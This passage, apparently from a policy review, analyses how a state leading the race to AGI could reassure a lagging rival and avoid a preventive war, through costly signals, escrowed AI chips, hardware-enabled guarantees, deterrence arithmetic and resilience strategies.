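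Expensive gestures do not solve this problem. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 1 to a leader that intends to leave its rivals alone. It is worth more, say 6, to a leader that intends to overthrow them, because that leader also gains from the overthrow. The aggressive leader would spend any sum on reassurance that the peaceful leader would, so the laggard cannot use the spending to tell them apart. Patell and Guest therefore set aside costs that a leader bears whatever it does later.

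A state ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. It usually does this by making the promise in public, so that voters and allies will punish a leader who breaks it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from doing so. Other countries could punish the United States only as long as it needed them, and a state with a decisive advantage might not need them.

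A larger penalty might work better. The United States could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if Washington broke its word. But a fixed sum would matter less as the American economy grew. A trillion dollars is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy, but would be only about 0.5% after ten years of 20% annual growth. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country outside American control, where American companies could still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. A leader strong enough to defeat a great power might also be able to take the chips back, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at once.

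### Giving up the ability to attack

A leader could go further and make itself incapable of aggression. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The leader might build AI systems that cannot design new strategic weapons, or that refuse to help anyone overthrow a foreign government. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields.

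Guarantees like these would remove a laggard's fear if it could trust them. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. An inspector who found a system well behaved could therefore not be sure that it would stay that way. The laggard would also have to be sure that the leader had no secret system, and that the approved one would not help to build a successor without the same limits. Even a harmless system that was good at science might make discoveries with military uses.

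Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control fails for a similar reason. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspecting one exposes secrets about the other. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would use watermarks or separate hardware to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. This might help a laggard see what it was facing, but it would not limit how powerful the leader's systems became.

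One version of these guarantees closely matches the laggard's position. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes limits built into AI chips that could serve two purposes. A balance-of-power guarantee would ensure that AI did not much change the relative strength of the major states. A sovereignty guarantee would ensure only that one state's AI did not undermine another's nuclear deterrent, even if the balance shifted. A leader might accept the sovereignty guarantee because it could still grow richer and stronger in other ways. According to Patell and Guest, the technology might take several years to develop, and the limits would not stop a general scientific advance from helping with submarine detection.

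Patell and Guest also list steps that need no new technology, such as stricter rules for Congress's consent to a first strike. But such rules could easily fail to cover the strikes they are meant to prevent. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Some steps could backfire, because new rules for secret weapons developed with AI would suggest that such weapons were on the way.

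The leader's own interests may reassure a laggard more than its promises do. Delaney points out that overthrowing a rival might not be worthwhile even for a state with a decisive advantage. The leader would divert resources from its own growth, lose trade, and put its cities at risk if part of the rival's arsenal survived. This argument reassures a laggard only as long as it has warheads that the leader cannot find.

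Restraint in this sense means only that the leader promises not to threaten the laggard's survival. The leader could keep that promise and still take islands, win over the laggard's allies and drive its companies out of foreign markets. The policy addresses the losses most likely to provoke a nuclear gamble and does nothing about the rest of the decline, which limits what the leader has to give up. But the laggard would have to believe that the leader knew which losses threatened the laggard's survival, and the two might disagree about which losses are small.

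### How doubt makes promises easier

Patell and Guest's analysis is most pessimistic when the laggard is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. If the laggard had the doubts described earlier, a promise would need to provide much less reassurance.

Suppose the laggard thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the leader will get one if so, and a 30% chance that the leader would then use it to disarm the laggard. It would then put its overall risk of being disarmed at 7.5%. In the earlier example, where the laggard could attack preventively with total losses of 0.2, a risk of about 2.5% was enough to make attacking look better than waiting. To make waiting look better, assurances would have to lower the 30% to a little under 10%, a large change in belief but well short of complete trust.

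The leader could get the same result by increasing the laggard's losses from an attack. If those losses were 0.4, the laggard would not attack until the risk reached about 9%, so at 7.5% it would prefer to wait. Reassurance and defence can therefore partly replace each other. Mueller treats them as parallel options, sorting the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards such as shared technology. Threats work worst against the attacks a laggard would probably try first, such as cyberattacks or cutting cables, because the leader may not be able to prove who was responsible.

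Patell and Guest note that if the laggard expects the leader's advantage to be temporary, a promise has to last only until the situation changes. Chips held in escrow for a fixed period would give the laggard a few years of safety in which to rebuild a balance.

Doubt about the leader's ability does not always calm a laggard, which may overrate that ability as easily as underrate it and may attribute private companies' actions to the leader's government. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of American state power. A laggard might likewise treat a company's boast about its next model as evidence of state power.

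Fear of AI itself could give both sides a reason to hold back. In Tan's model, the danger of a misaligned AGI did not slow the race, because both states suffered it regardless of which went first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that dangers that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation. The difference matters to a laggard because it can offer the leader little besides a safer pace.

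### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to worry less about who wins the AGI race. They want Washington to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and keep as many options open as it can, whatever course AGI takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

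Much of this makes sense whether or not AGI arrives soon. Burdette and Demelash likewise favour dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, since an attack is less tempting if no single building matters much. Another advantage for a leader is that the plan does not depend on a rival's trust.

Hardening conflicts with the sabotage proposal, however. Delaney observes that people who want mutual sabotage to keep the peace should prefer remote data centres with imperfect security, because a laggard could then see what was happening inside and disrupt it without killing many people. If the leader closes off quiet sabotage, a frightened laggard can only accept the situation or try something much more violent. Powell found that partial missile defences would probably make a leader press its interests harder, and a leader that felt safe behind hardened infrastructure might do the same.

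Rideout would give the laggard no information about how the leader would treat it afterwards. Combining rideout with restraint would address more of the danger, but Washington would have to spend heavily on its own protection while persuading Beijing that the spending was not preparation for an attack.

A laggard could follow much the same advice. It could keep its launch systems off any network, put more missiles on submarines, reduce its dependence on the leader's technology, and spend what remains on staying a few steps behind the leader. The government would give up a good deal of influence but gain some protection against the outcome it feared most. Russia and China have done something similar with their arsenals when they feared that American technology would overtake them.
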